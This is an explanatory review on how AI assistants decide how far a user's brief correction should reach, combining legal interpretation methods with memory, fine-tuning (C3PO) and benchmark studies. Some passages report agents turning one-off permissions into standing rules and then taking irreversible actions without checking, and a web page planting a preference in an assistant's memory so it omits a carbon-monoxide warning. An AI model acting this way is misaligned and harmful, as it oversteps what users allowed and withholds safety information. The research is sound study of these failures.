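# How far an AI model should extend a user's correction: what legal rules of interpretation can and cannot settle

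## What a short correction leaves open, and why courts have met the problem before

People often correct AI assistants, usually in a sentence or two. A correction is a short natural-language message in which a user objects to something a model did and says or implies what to do instead. The model then has to work out the correction's reach, which is the set of future situations in which it should behave differently because of what the user wrote. Machine-learning papers call this scope. Courts face a similar question when they hear a case that the person who wrote a short rule never thought about, and over the past few years some lawyers and computer scientists have proposed applying the courts' methods to AI.

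Suppose a user asks an assistant to draft an email to a client. The draft comes back with a heading and a bulleted list, and the user writes: "No bullet points, headings or other formatting. It looks like a machine wrote it." The model rewrites the email in plain paragraphs, and so far there's nothing to argue about. The trouble starts with the next request, because the user might have meant any of these:

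1. No formatting in this email.
2. No formatting in emails to this client.
3. No formatting in any work email.
4. No formatting in any prose the model writes for this user.
5. No formatting in anything, including recipes and code documentation.

All five readings fit the user's words. If the model changes only this one email, the user will have to repeat the correction for the next one. If it applies the correction to everything, it will write a list of ingredients as a paragraph, which almost nobody wants. A human assistant would probably drop the formatting from client emails and wait to see whether anyone objected. But that guess draws on years of dealing with bosses and clients, and it isn't obvious how to write it down as a method.

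### The dimensions of reach

The list runs from narrow to wide, but several things vary separately, so the model has to decide more than how broadly to apply the correction.

Task and audience are the easiest to confuse. The task is the kind of text the model is writing, and the audience is whoever will read it. If a user corrects an email to a client, a later proposal for the same client changes only the task, while an email to the user's sister changes only the audience. *PersonaMail* (2026), a study of AI-assisted email writing, describes people's writing strategies as organised around their relationship with the recipient, so audience plausibly matters a good deal for email. Models seem to handle it badly. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied stored preferences, which are statements about what a user likes that an assistant keeps in memory and sees again in later conversations.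 It tested whether models hold back such a preference when writing to a third party for whom it would be inappropriate. Even frontier models struggled, and the paper concluded that models treat preferences as "globally enforceable rules".

The user may also want plain text only temporarily, because this client is touchy this week. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies personal agents, meaning assistants that act on someone's behalf over months, and defines each preference by user, context, attribute and time. With two contexts (work and personal life) and 14 attributes, such as tone or how often the agent contacts the user unprompted, each user has 28 cells, and the setting in any cell can change after something goes wrong. Of 56 pairings of a user with an attribute, 18 had different settings in the two contexts. The users were simulated, with personalities drawn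 from characters in two television comedies, so 18 in 56 should not be taken as a rate for real people. The grid is still a useful way to describe how far a correction should extend. A correction is evidence about one cell at one moment, and the agent has to decide which other cells should change with it.

The grid doesn't cover strength, meaning how much it takes to override the correction. Suppose the client writes back and asks for the five options as a numbered list. Most people would think the client's request overrides the ban, but the user never said so.

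Finally, someone has to decide which features of the output the correction covers. It certainly covers bullet points and headings, and probably bold type and tables. Paragraph breaks are also formatting, in a sense, but the user surely wants to keep them. The complaint about looking machine-made could even extend to stock phrases like "I hope this finds you well", which aren't formatting.

Users sometimes settle part of this themselves. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on teaching a model from one sentence of feedback, uses the example "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." The user names the task, the audience and the feature, leaving open only how long the correction lasts and how strong it is. Even with feedback this specific, some requests resemble the ones it covers but fall outside its scope. The researchers call these near-scope prompts.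 In one of their examples, a user wants only code, with no explanation, in reply to specific Python coding questions. The model should still answer normally when asked whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing, because that question mentions Python but isn't a coding question. Calling a prompt "near-scope" assumes that somebody has already decided where the correction stops applying, and nobody has decided that for the email correction.

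### Two ways to get it wrong

Over-extension is applying a correction where the user did not want it. Under-extension is failing to apply it where the user did.

Over-extending a correction can deprive users of information they need. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, gave five models 100 everyday questions about matters like health, money and safety, and varied only what the assistant's memory held about the user. One version added the line "Prefers short, simple answers". For the worst model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of answers that left out at least one critical item rose from 16% to 64%. For the two best, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, it rose from 4% to 14% and 12% respectively. Across the five models, between 78% and 96% of these incomplete answers gave no hint that anything was missing. A user who once asked for brevity may well have been thinking of rambling emails,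 but can now get an answer about a medical or legal decision that omits something critical.

The line was a stored preference written by the experimenter, not a correction typed by a user. A language model drafted the list of critical items, a second one checked it, and Cahyono alone reviewed it, so the claim that users would have wanted the missing items is partly a judgement, though it seems a safe one for most safety warnings. In the paper's most alarming example, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, and the assistant answers "Under an eave or awning", without mentioning carbon monoxide. That answer followed a preference that a web page had planted in the assistant's memory, so it is evidence about an attack. When the memory held the user's own stated preference for short answers, the same model gave a 23-word reply that still included the warning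 about distance.

Li and colleagues give an example of under-extension that looks much more like a real correction. A simulated user had objected to a reminder that the agent sent unprompted. When a similar situation later came up at work, the agent had to choose how freely to make contact. All four memory systems tested had stored the objection, but only one, which gives the model a whole file of notes, showed it to the agent. The other three search their records for relevant passages, and they retrieved the earlier reminder or other past events without the objection. With each of those three, the agent chose the high level of contact the user had already complained about. One unwanted reminder does little harm, but a user who has to repeat the same complaint every week will reasonably conclude that complaining is pointless.

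The same experiment suggests that better memory does not fix both errors. The notes file raised the share of correctly chosen settings from about 50% with no memory to 59%. But where a user wanted one thing at work and another at home, the agent with the notes file got both right only 14% of the time, against 22% with no memory. The user who disliked reminders had also asked, in a personal session, to deal with one task at a time. The notes recorded this as a general rule, and the agent then followed it at work, where the user wanted something else. Yoon and colleagues similarly report that the models that adhere most strongly to preferences also over-apply them more. So telling a model to take corrections more seriously will probably trade one kind of error for the other, unless it also has guidance on where to stop applying them.

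### How a court bounds a short rule

Lawyers have argued for decades about an imaginary law that reads "No vehicles in the park." *Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023), a guide written for the US Congress by its research service, opens with this example. The law presumably bans a minivan full of young soccer players, but it is unclear whether it also bans a bicycle, a baby stroller, an ambulance coming for someone who has collapsed, or a World War II truck that the city wants to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. The rule's author had some central case in mind and used a general word, and the hard cases came later. The email correction has the same structure, with "formatting" as the general word.

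A court usually can't find out what the legislature intended for a new case, because the legislature never considered it. Brannon quotes the judge Learned Hand on lawmakers in this position: "it had not occurred to their minds." Similarly, the user who complained about the client email wasn't thinking about recipes. Courts therefore ask what a reasonable person would have meant, which lawyers call objective intent, and the two main schools of interpretation disagree about who that reasonable person is.

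Textualists read a rule by what its words would convey to a reasonable reader in context. Purposivists read it by the aim it was meant to serve, asking what problem a reasonable legislator was trying to solve. The 2006 Supreme Court case *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* shows how the choice can decide a dispute. Parents had won a lawsuit over their disabled child's education and wanted the school district to repay what they had spent on an expert. The statute let courts award "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs". Justice Alito, for the majority, held that these words don't even hint at experts. Justice Breyer, dissenting, would have allowed the expense, based on the record of Congress's deliberations and the law's basic purpose of guaranteeing disabled children a good public education. He conceded that this was the less natural reading of the language.

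Judges often begin with the ordinary meaning of a statute's disputed words and look at the rest of the statute. They may then turn to the legislature's records, or to how the law has worked so far and how it would work under each reading. They also use two kinds of canons, which are standing presumptions about how to read legal texts.

A linguistic canon (Brannon's term is "semantic") is a maxim about how people normally use words. One such canon says that a limiting phrase ordinarily modifies only what comes immediately before it. The Supreme Court illustrated it with parents who leave a teenage son alone for the weekend and warn him not to throw a party or do anything else that damages the house. If the son throws a party and nothing is damaged, he has still disobeyed, because "that damages the house" modifies only "anything else" and does not limit the ban on parties.

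A substantive canon, by contrast, is a presumption for or against a kind of outcome. For instance, American courts presume that Congress means to stay within the Constitution, so they look for a reading of a statute that avoids constitutional problems. Grammar plays little part in this, because the judge is relying on a view about what the legislature would ordinarily want.

Few judges stick to one method. A survey of 42 federal appeals judges by Abbe Gluck and Richard Posner, which Brannon cites, described the prevailing approach as "intentional eclecticism". In a 2017 case about who may serve as an acting government official, the majority and the dissent reached opposite conclusions even though both started from the text and considered many of the same sources. The law therefore contains a well-developed list of things to consider and a long-running argument about which should count for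 more, but no finished procedure that could be copied into a model.

### The idea of lending these methods to AI

The proposal is only a few years old. In *Law Informs Code* (2022), Nay pointed out that legislators can't predict every circumstance in which their laws will apply, and that people who try to specify goals for an AI system have the same problem. Nay listed statutory interpretation among the legal tools that might help. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), Caputo compared the alignment of AI models with judging.

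This idea now has a research programme, called legal alignment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. The paper divides legal alignment into three pathways. The first is to have AI systems comply with the content of the law. The second is to use the law's methods of interpretation, including textualism, purposivism and the canons, to guide how a model reasons about new situations. The third is to borrow legal structures, such as the law governing agents who act for someone else.

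Young (2025) made a similar suggestion in *Is AI Alignment Missing an Interpretive Layer?*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum where AI is a frequent topic. Under this proposal, a model would have to consult a hierarchy of canons whenever it interprets an instruction, with broad principles at the top, then the norms of a field such as medicine or finance, then agreed definitions of the field's key terms. The post contains no experiment or worked example. The forum's moderators rejected it as below their quality bar for writing about AI, and it drew no comments. It is relevant here mainly because it covers instructions in general, which would include a user's remark about an email.

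Most of the other work does not address users' corrections. Kolt and colleagues illustrate their discussion of interpretation with documents in which companies set out how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested interpretive instructions on models, but it also dealt with principles of this sort, which developers mostly write. The passage in the legal alignment survey most relevant to a user's correction is on agency law, under which an agent must follow the principal's instructions and sometimes must ask what they mean. Stephan and colleagues studied feedback of the kind users give, but they treated how far it should apply as a training problem.

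The gap matters because a user's correction is so different from a developer's principle. The principle is general from the start, and its authors can revise it when readers disagree about what it covers. The user with the client email typed two sentences about one draft, probably in some irritation, and gave no thought to the wording.

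## How a correction changes a model, and where its reach gets decided

During the conversation about the client email, the correction works because the model produces each reply from all the text it is given, including the complaint about bullet points. Once the user starts a new conversation, the complaint is gone, and the headings come back unless some system has carried the correction over. The system can save the correction as text and include it in the model's input later, or it can train the model, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Either way, usually something other than the user determines which later requests the correction affects.

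### Matching new requests to old corrections

*Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes FBNet, an early feedback memory that used a similarity score to determine where a correction applied. FBNet was built around a model that writes plans for everyday goals. For the goal of seeing an alligator, the model produced a plan in which driving to the zoo and getting in the car could happen in either order, and the user commented, "Get in a car before driving." FBNet stored the comment with the faulty plan. When given a new plan, it compared the plan's meaning with those of the stored plans and reused a comment if the similarity score passed 0.9. The researchers assumed that feedback on one error should apply to any similar error. The gains on new plans were modest, up to 7 points in a controlled setting, compared with up to 30 when the system received the right comment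 directly.

Under this scheme, the comment applies to any case close enough to the original one. The designers chose what counts as close, and nobody interprets the comment itself.

Many later memory systems search by comparing the text of the new request with the stored records, which works badly for formatting. Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, point out that a rule about writing "USD" next to amounts has nothing in common with a question about a company called Beta Inc. Similarly, "No bullet points" doesn't resemble a request to chase a client about a late invoice, so the search may never find it. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the search in effect left most corrections with no reach, and the missing complaint about reminders was typical. With the three search-based memories, an applicable preference about how to deal with the user reached the model in 7 of 334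 sampled cases, compared with 60 of 111 with the notes file.

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, replaced the fixed cut-off with a classifier trained to judge whether an edit is relevant to an input. Model editing tries to change a few of a trained model's answers without changing the rest. They defined an edit's scope as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit changes. Suppose the edit is that Boris Johnson is the UK's prime minister. The scope includes rephrasings of "Who is the UK's prime minister?", the question "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" and a true-or-false question about Theresa May. They called an input a hard in-scope example if it takes some reasoning to see that the edit affects it. A hard out-of-scope example looks related to the edit but should keep its old answer, much like a near-scope prompt.

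The SERAC system leaves the original model unchanged and stores a list of edits separately. For each new input, a small classifier estimates the probability that the input falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second model answers as though that edit were true. Otherwise, the original model answers.

For facts this is a good definition, because logic settles most of the cases. If you know who the prime minister is, you know whether it is Theresa May. But a dislike of bullet points doesn't logically settle whether a proposal should have headings, and that question has no true answer. Mitchell and colleagues saw a version of this problem and wrote that the correct scope of an edit "may be unknown or ambiguous". They trained the classifier on examples already sorted into in-scope and out-of-scope, so it learns whatever boundary the people who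 built the dataset drew. They also tried edits to a chatbot's attitudes, which are closer to a matter of taste. One edit gave the chatbot a positive view of singing in the shower. The in-scope question was how it felt about singing in the shower, and the out-of-scope question was about the ending of *Game of Thrones*. A user's correction would seldom produce cases so easy to tell apart.

### Who writes the note

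Current assistants often let a language model write down what it has learned. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude keeps notes based on the user's corrections. The program stores separate notes for each code repository and loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them at the start of every session there. So a correction applies to every session in that project and none outside it, whatever the user intended. That default suits a rule about a project's tests better than a rule about prose style. Users can set a different boundary by writing their own instruction file for a project, everything they do, or a whole organisation.

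Inside that boundary, the wording of the note matters. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) distinguish two points at which a correction can be extended too far. Write-time overgeneralization happens when the note made from a conversation covers situations in which the lesson of that conversation isn't warranted. If the user complained about the formatting of one client email and the note reads "User dislikes formatting", the note is already too broad before any new request arrives. Read-time overgeneralization happens when the model acts on a note in a situation that the note's wording doesn't cover.

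To measure the first kind, the researchers gave agents small coding tasks, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user objected with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent then wrote a note. A model rated each instruction and each note on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion up to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the instruction that prompted them, by about two levels on average. In another condition, the user said "you should prioritize speed here", but only 32 of 575 notes limited the priority to that task.

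These figures probably overstate how careless the note-writers were. The agents had a reminder to keep a note about the user that would help in future sessions, which strongly encourages writing a standing rule. "You don't need to keep asking me" could also easily be a complaint about a habit, not just one chore. And the standard for calling a note too broad was itself the rating model's interpretation of the instructions. Still, these points don't easily explain the differences between models, which all faced much the same set-up. Between 69% and 94% of the notes from the five Claude models stated a standing rule, but only 15% of those from GPT-5.6 did, so the reach of a user's correction can depend on which company's model takes the notes.

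A narrower note does not guarantee narrower behaviour. Liang and colleagues tested the notes on simulated high-stakes tasks, where the agent should check before taking an irreversible action. With notes rated at the middle of the breadth scale or below, the agent still acted without checking in 79% of cases, against 86% with the broadest notes. The researchers also gave agents the raw transcript instead of a note, which kept all the original context. For two of the models, the rate of acting without checking still rose from under 1% to between 10% and 60%, depending on the tasks. Writing the limits down is therefore not enough, because the model rereads the memory each time and can extend it then.

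Some recent systems make the decision about reach a separate step. In *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a language model runs in the background while a coding agent works, and decides whether a correction should outlast the current task. If so, it also decides whether the correction covers one project or all of them, with any conditions and exceptions. When it can't work out the scope, the rule stays inactive. The researchers compared ways of supplying past corrections to six models, using 29 checks drawn from real coding sessions. With no rules, the models satisfied 31.6% of the checks. This rose to 42.5% with a memory that searched for relevant records, and to 55.0% with all the rules in the prompt. Supplying only the relevant rules gave 54.0%, so leaving out the others did not help. The models satisfied 70.1% of the checks when the rules had an explicit scope and a checker enforced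 them while the agent worked.

That last result combines two changes, and the checker may account for most of the improvement. Every check also concerned a preference that applied to the task, so the score measures under-extension and would not show whether a rule had been applied too broadly.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system also turns corrections into explicit rules, each with a trigger that determines when the agent sees it. But their compiler, a language model, first labels each rule as format or content, and the agent sees format rules at the start of every task. With the email correction labeled as format, the agent would see a ban on formatting even before writing a recipe, unless the compiler had written "in client emails" into the rule itself. The approach reached 95% compliance on the researchers' own benchmark, against 55% for simple retrieval. In each scenario they supplied corrections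 while the agent worked on one company and tested it on another, so they had already decided what should carry over in these cases.

A correction's strength can also depend on a designer's default. *MAESTRO* (2026), a system that adapts an app's screens to the user's preferences, has a language model list the stages of a task at which each preference applies. It also marks each preference as hard or soft, using cues such as "must" and "prefer", and treats unclear cases as soft. "No bullet points" contains neither kind of cue, so it would presumably count as soft, and the client who asked for a numbered list would get one. That result is sensible, but the same default would be wrong for a user with a serious objection to lists.

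### Training the correction into the weights

The older way to put an instruction into a model's weights is context distillation. A model answers a set of requests with the instruction in its prompt, and training then teaches it to give the same answers without the instruction. This suits rules like "Always be nice!", which should hold everywhere. For the email correction, somebody has to choose which requests to use. If they are all client emails, the training data contain nothing about recipes, but the model's recipes may still change because the same weights produce both.

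Stephan and colleagues designed a method to prevent this in 2024. They called it C3PO, short for Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization. It starts from a single sentence of feedback and needs no further help from the user:

1. GPT-4, then a leading model, lists categories of request slightly broader than the ones the feedback covers.
2. Within each category, GPT-4 invents in-scope prompts, where the feedback applies, and near-scope prompts, where it doesn't. The researchers add unrelated prompts from a public dataset.
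3. The model that received the feedback answers all of these as it normally would.
4. For the in-scope prompts only, the same model revises its answers to follow the feedback.

Training then minimises a quantity called the loss, which has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C3PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(D_{\text{in}}) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{out}}) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{near}})$$

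Here $D_{\text{in}}$, $D_{\text{out}}$ and $D_{\text{near}}$ are the datasets built from the in-scope, unrelated and near-scope prompts. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the second and third parts count. The first part pushes the model towards the feedback, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training on pairs of answers where one is better:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

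In this formula $x$ is a prompt, $y^+$ the revised answer and $y^-$ the original one. The probability that the model in training gives to an answer is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_0$ is the probability the untouched model gave it. Each fraction therefore measures how much likelier an answer has become. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset. The loss falls as the revised answers gain probability relative to the originals. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model should move, with smaller values allowing larger changes. (Stephan and colleagues leave $\beta$ out of their printed formula but train with 0.1.)

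The other two parts use ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

This time $y$ is the untouched model's answer, so these terms reward the model for answering as it did before. The researchers set $\lambda_1$ to 0.2. Raising $\lambda_2$ above 0.1 made the model follow the feedback much less and barely reduced over-extension further.

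Stephan and colleagues worked out what the preference term would produce if training were perfect. At $\beta = 1$, the model would answer in-scope prompts just as it does when someone asks it to revise. Below 1, it would exaggerate the difference between the revised and original answers. At $\beta = 0.1$, the preference term therefore pushes the model some way past the revisions, and the two steadying terms have more to counteract.

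### What C3PO achieved

The researchers tested the method on Mistral-7B, a small model by today's standards, with 100 pieces of feedback. They wrote half and GPT-4 wrote the rest. Simple programs scored the easily checked cases, such as length limits, and GPT-4 graded the others. Adherence measures how much better the corrected model follows the feedback than the original does on in-scope prompts. A score of 1 means much better and 0 means no difference. Unwanted change is the average size of the shift, in either direction, on near-scope and unrelated prompts. The overall score is the average of adherence and one minus unwanted change.

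| Method | Adherence | Unwanted change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Feedback in the prompt, reasoning first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Context distillation | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| Context distillation with steadying examples | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO alone | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt gave the best adherence but nearly the worst over-extension. C3PO had somewhat lower adherence but removed about 70% of the unwanted change. DPO without the steadying terms did badly on both measures.

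In one example of unwanted change, the feedback was to use a question-and-answer format in a healthcare clinic's brochures, and the near-scope prompt was about developing a chatbot to help patients with insurance. With the feedback in its prompt, the model wrote an ordinary overview and added a section about FAQ brochures. After context distillation, it wrote the entire answer as questions and answers.

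The second row of the table is the most discouraging for anyone who hopes a model can work out a correction's reach by reasoning about it. The prompt told the model to explain in two or three sentences whether the feedback applied, and to use it "only if applicable". Unwanted change fell by half, but adherence also fell by two-fifths. If the model had become better at telling the cases apart, adherence would have held up, but the gap between the two scores narrowed slightly, from 0.174 to 0.156. The most likely explanation is that the instruction explicitly allowed the model to reject feedback, and it did so more often whether or not the feedback applied. Current models reason far better than Mistral-7B, so the result doesn't show that the approach fails today. But it shows that over-extension can fall just because a model applies feedback less often, and a test that measures only over-extension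 can't distinguish this from better judgement.

### The guess inside the training data

C3PO's success depends on GPT-4 sorting the prompts correctly, and the experiment made the sorting easy. GPT-4 wrote feedback by joining an effect ("be more concise") to a domain ("writing an email to my boss Jared") with a word like "when" or "for", so the feedback already stated where it applied. The instructions for inventing prompts also excluded doubtful cases. In-scope prompts had to be "so clearly within the topic" that a person would always edit the answer, and near-scope prompts had to be so clearly outside it that a person never would.

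The email correction names no domain, so GPT-4 would have to supply one. If it picked emails to clients, a request for a client proposal could become a near-scope prompt, and training would reinforce the model's use of headings in proposals. If it picked business writing, the same request would be in scope, and training would remove the headings. The formula works equally well in both cases. The test scores could also be equally high, because the researchers drew the test prompts from the same categories as the training prompts. A high score means that the model applies the feedback within the scope GPT-4 chose, which may not be the scope the user intended.

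So C3PO moves the interpretive question to an earlier stage without answering it. The loss does what it should once somebody has decided where the correction applies, so a better way of reading corrections, legal or otherwise, would have to be used when GPT-4 invents the prompts. A mistake made there is also hard for the user to find, because it ends up in the model's weights rather than in a file of notes, where the user could read a line such as "User dislikes formatting" and delete it.

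Corrections stored in weights may be easy to combine, which is one practical advantage. C3PO trains a small set of additional weights (a method called LoRA) and leaves the original ones unchanged. Stephan and colleagues trained a separate set for each of 20 pieces of feedback and added the sets together in ten pairs. The combined models followed both pieces of feedback about as well as models trained on one, with no increase in unwanted change. Ten pairs is a small test, though, and a regular user could make dozens of corrections, some of them conflicting.

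### Learning from comments and edits since C3PO

Later methods have mostly tried to use more of the information in the feedback. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, arranges these methods by how much of a written critique survives training, from the full text down to a single number. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that a number can erase the difference between critiques, since a comment that an answer is right but wordy and one that it is short but full of typos might both become 0.8. They instead train a model on answers paired with the comments those answers received, then prompt it for an answer that would earn a favourable comment. This preserves the user's objection and any limits the user stated. But each comment stays attached to the one request that prompted it, and how far the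 model applies the correction to other requests depends on how it happens to generalise.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies a similar idea to complaints in ordinary conversations. In its example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, doesn't get one, and writes "I said YES or NO only." The method compares the probability the model gives each word of its original answer with and without the complaint. Training then encourages the words that the complaint makes more likely and discourages the others. For the email, this would presumably discourage the bullet points in that draft. Unlike C3PO, which uses GPT-4's guess about neighbouring requests, this method uses only the draft and the complaint.

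Edits contain even less information about reach. If the user deletes the bullet points without comment, the system has only the two versions. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes treating the edited version as a target to imitate, or treating the pair as evidence that the user prefers the edited version to the original. Neither method shows whether the user would make the same edit to a proposal. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) describes PRELUDE, a 2024 benchmark for learning from edits in which each simulated user has different preferences for different topics. The system has to discover where each preference applies, but the benchmark's designers set those boundaries in advance.

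*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) combines the two routes by keeping written hypotheses about the user and also training the weights. One copy of the model receives the hypotheses and the user's next message, and a second copy learns to give the same answers from the hypotheses alone. In principle, a hypothesis could state where a preference applies, which would give the training an explicit scope to follow.

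Training on conversations could also extend a correction to other people. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) discusses what an assistant should learn when a user rejects a travel itinerary. The lesson might apply to that session, that user, a group of similar users or everyone. In all five readings of the email correction, it concerned only one person's writing. If a company trains a single shared model on its users' complaints, a remark about one client email could slightly change the emails it writes for people who like bullet points.

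## How far current models carry a preference into situations it does not fit

Suppose an assistant has saved the complaint about the client email, and the model can see it when the user's next request arrives. The model still has to judge whether the complaint applies. Several recent benchmarks measure how well models make this kind of judgement, though most use stored preferences instead of corrections.

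A good test has to measure both how often a model applies a preference where it doesn't fit and how often it fails to apply one where it does, because a model can over-extend less just by following feedback less often, as Mistral-7B apparently did in the C3PO experiments. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the preference and the request the same and changing only the user's circumstances.

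### The same preference in two situations

In one stored preference in PairPref, the user needs food hot enough to numb the mouth. The user is at a noodle place and asks, "What should I order?" In one version nobody else is eating from the user's bowl, and in the other someone is sharing it and has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The preference is true in both versions but should guide the answer only in the first. The text contains no instruction to ignore the preference, so the model has to recognize that a second person will be eating the food.

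The 1,227 pairs cover 45 preferences about things like food, films and daily routines. The largest group, with 296 pairs, changes who the recommendation is for. Other pairs vary the user's company, budget, health or mood. The preference always appears in the model's input, in a list of 16 memories, so a model can't fail because a search missed it.

Lu and colleagues ran each pair in two tracks. In the selection track, the model picks from four ready-made replies, which are the same in both situations. One reply follows the preference, two set it aside (one openly), and one answers a different question. In the free-generation track, the model writes its own answer.

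The main measure for selection is the difference between two rates:

$$\Delta = \text{Use}^{+} - \text{Use}^{-}$$

Here $\text{Use}^{+}$ is how often the model uses the preference where it fits, and $\text{Use}^{-}$ is how often the model uses it where it doesn't fit. A model that always or never applies preferences scores 0, so applying them less often regardless of fit doesn't help. Pair success is stricter, because the model has to handle both situations correctly. In free writing, this means using the preference in one answer, leaving it out of the other, and giving advice that suits the circumstances both times. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, graded the written answers.

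| Model | Choosing: used where it fits (%) | Choosing: used where it doesn't (%) | Choosing: both right (%) | Writing: used in both (%) | Writing: both right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4 | 11.5 | 66.4 | 88.7 | 9.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 76.0 | 18.3 | 59.5 | 83.6 | 10.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2 | 14.7 | 57.9 | 71.0 | 17.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.1 | 18.4 | 58.4 | 90.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9 | 22.9 | 57.9 | 75.1 | 18.3 |
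| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.4 | 23.0 | 55.2 | 81.3 | 13.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 71.6 | 20.3 | 54.1 | 81.2 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1 | 57.4 | 23.6 | 92.0 | 3.6 |

Seven of the eight models did fairly well when choosing an answer, but all eight did badly in free writing. There, they used the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0% of pairs and got both answers right in only 3.6% to 18.3%. Claude Opus 5 was the best at choosing, but in its written answers, its average use of the preference differed by only 1.5 points between the two situations.

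### Why choosing well did not carry over to writing

Lu and colleagues also looked at only the pairs where a model had chosen correctly in both situations. The models still used the preference in both written answers between 71.8% and 92.2% of the time, so the bad answers can't be explained only by models misunderstanding the harder pairs.

In one example, a user who "only drinks hand-poured single-origin" coffee is at a market hall counter, paying with a prepaid wristband, and asks what to order. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply recommending a pour-over when the wristband had plenty of credit, and the one recommending the house drip coffee when there was only enough for the self-serve urn. But when it wrote its own answer for the second situation, it began "Skip the urn" and suggested spending the credit on food and walking to another shop for coffee. The grader marked this as a failure because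 the answer kept the preference and ignored the budget.

Lu and colleagues suggest four explanations, none of which they tested. A model may apply any preference that is relevant to the request without checking whether it suits the situation. It may give more weight to an explicit preference about the answer's content than to circumstances it has to piece together. It may also treat the preference as a requirement from the start and look for ways to satisfy it, such as sending the user to another shop. Finally, a model writing freely has to produce for itself an answer that sets the preference aside, while the ready-made replies already include one. If the missing alternative is the main problem, a model could do better by drafting one answer that follows the preference and one that doesn't, then choosing between them. For the email correction, it would draft the client proposal both with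 and without headings.

The gap between choosing and writing is probably smaller than the table suggests, though. When Lu and colleagues removed the memories, the five models still picked the preference-following reply 28 to 37 points more often in situations that suited it than in those that didn't. More than half of their apparent skill at choosing therefore didn't require knowing the preference. The standard for written answers was also strict, since even implicit reliance on the preference counted as using it.

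The coffee answer isn't obviously wrong, either. Someone who really drinks only hand-poured coffee might be glad to hear that the urn isn't worth the money. No human graded the written answers, so it's hard to know how many of the failures are this debatable. Human annotators did check the situations in a sample of 200 pairs, and supported the original labels in 180 of them. But the researchers had first rewritten situations in 107 of the 200 pairs, and the models had answered the original versions. The annotators supported the labels in all 93 pairs that the researchers hadn't rewritten.

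Lu and colleagues also dropped pairs where a written answer hedged, for example by recommending one dish if the user is alone and another with company. Dropping these and invalid outputs removed between 6% and 18% of the pairs, depending on the model. Excluding hedged answers seems reasonable when the user has already said who is at the table. But when a correction is ambiguous, offering both versions might be the best response.

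Even with generous allowances for all this, the result is bad. The situations are synthetic and in English, but they aren't unusual. A model that recommends numbingly hot noodles for a companion with hiccups would probably also remove the headings from a document that needs them.

### Relevance is the wrong question

Many memory systems try to prevent over-extension by showing the model only relevant memories. PairPref suggests that this isn't enough on its own. A classifier that looked at each pair's preference, request and situation marked the preference as relevant in both situations 98.6% of the time. This is correct, since a taste for hot food is relevant to any question about what to order. On the separate question of whether to apply the preference, the same classifier marked yes in 87.9% of the fitting situations and 25.2% of the others. The complaint about bullet points is also relevant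 to every document the user requests, so a relevance test would show it to the model each time.

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues tried an instruction explaining that a preference can be true without applying to the present case. In free writing, it helped GPT-6 Astra most, cutting its use of the preference in both situations from 71.0% to 54.0% and raising its pair success from 17.9% to 26.8%. The four other models with complete results changed little, and two of them used the preference in both situations slightly more often. In the selection track, the instruction made all eight models misuse the preference less, but seven also used it less where it fitted.

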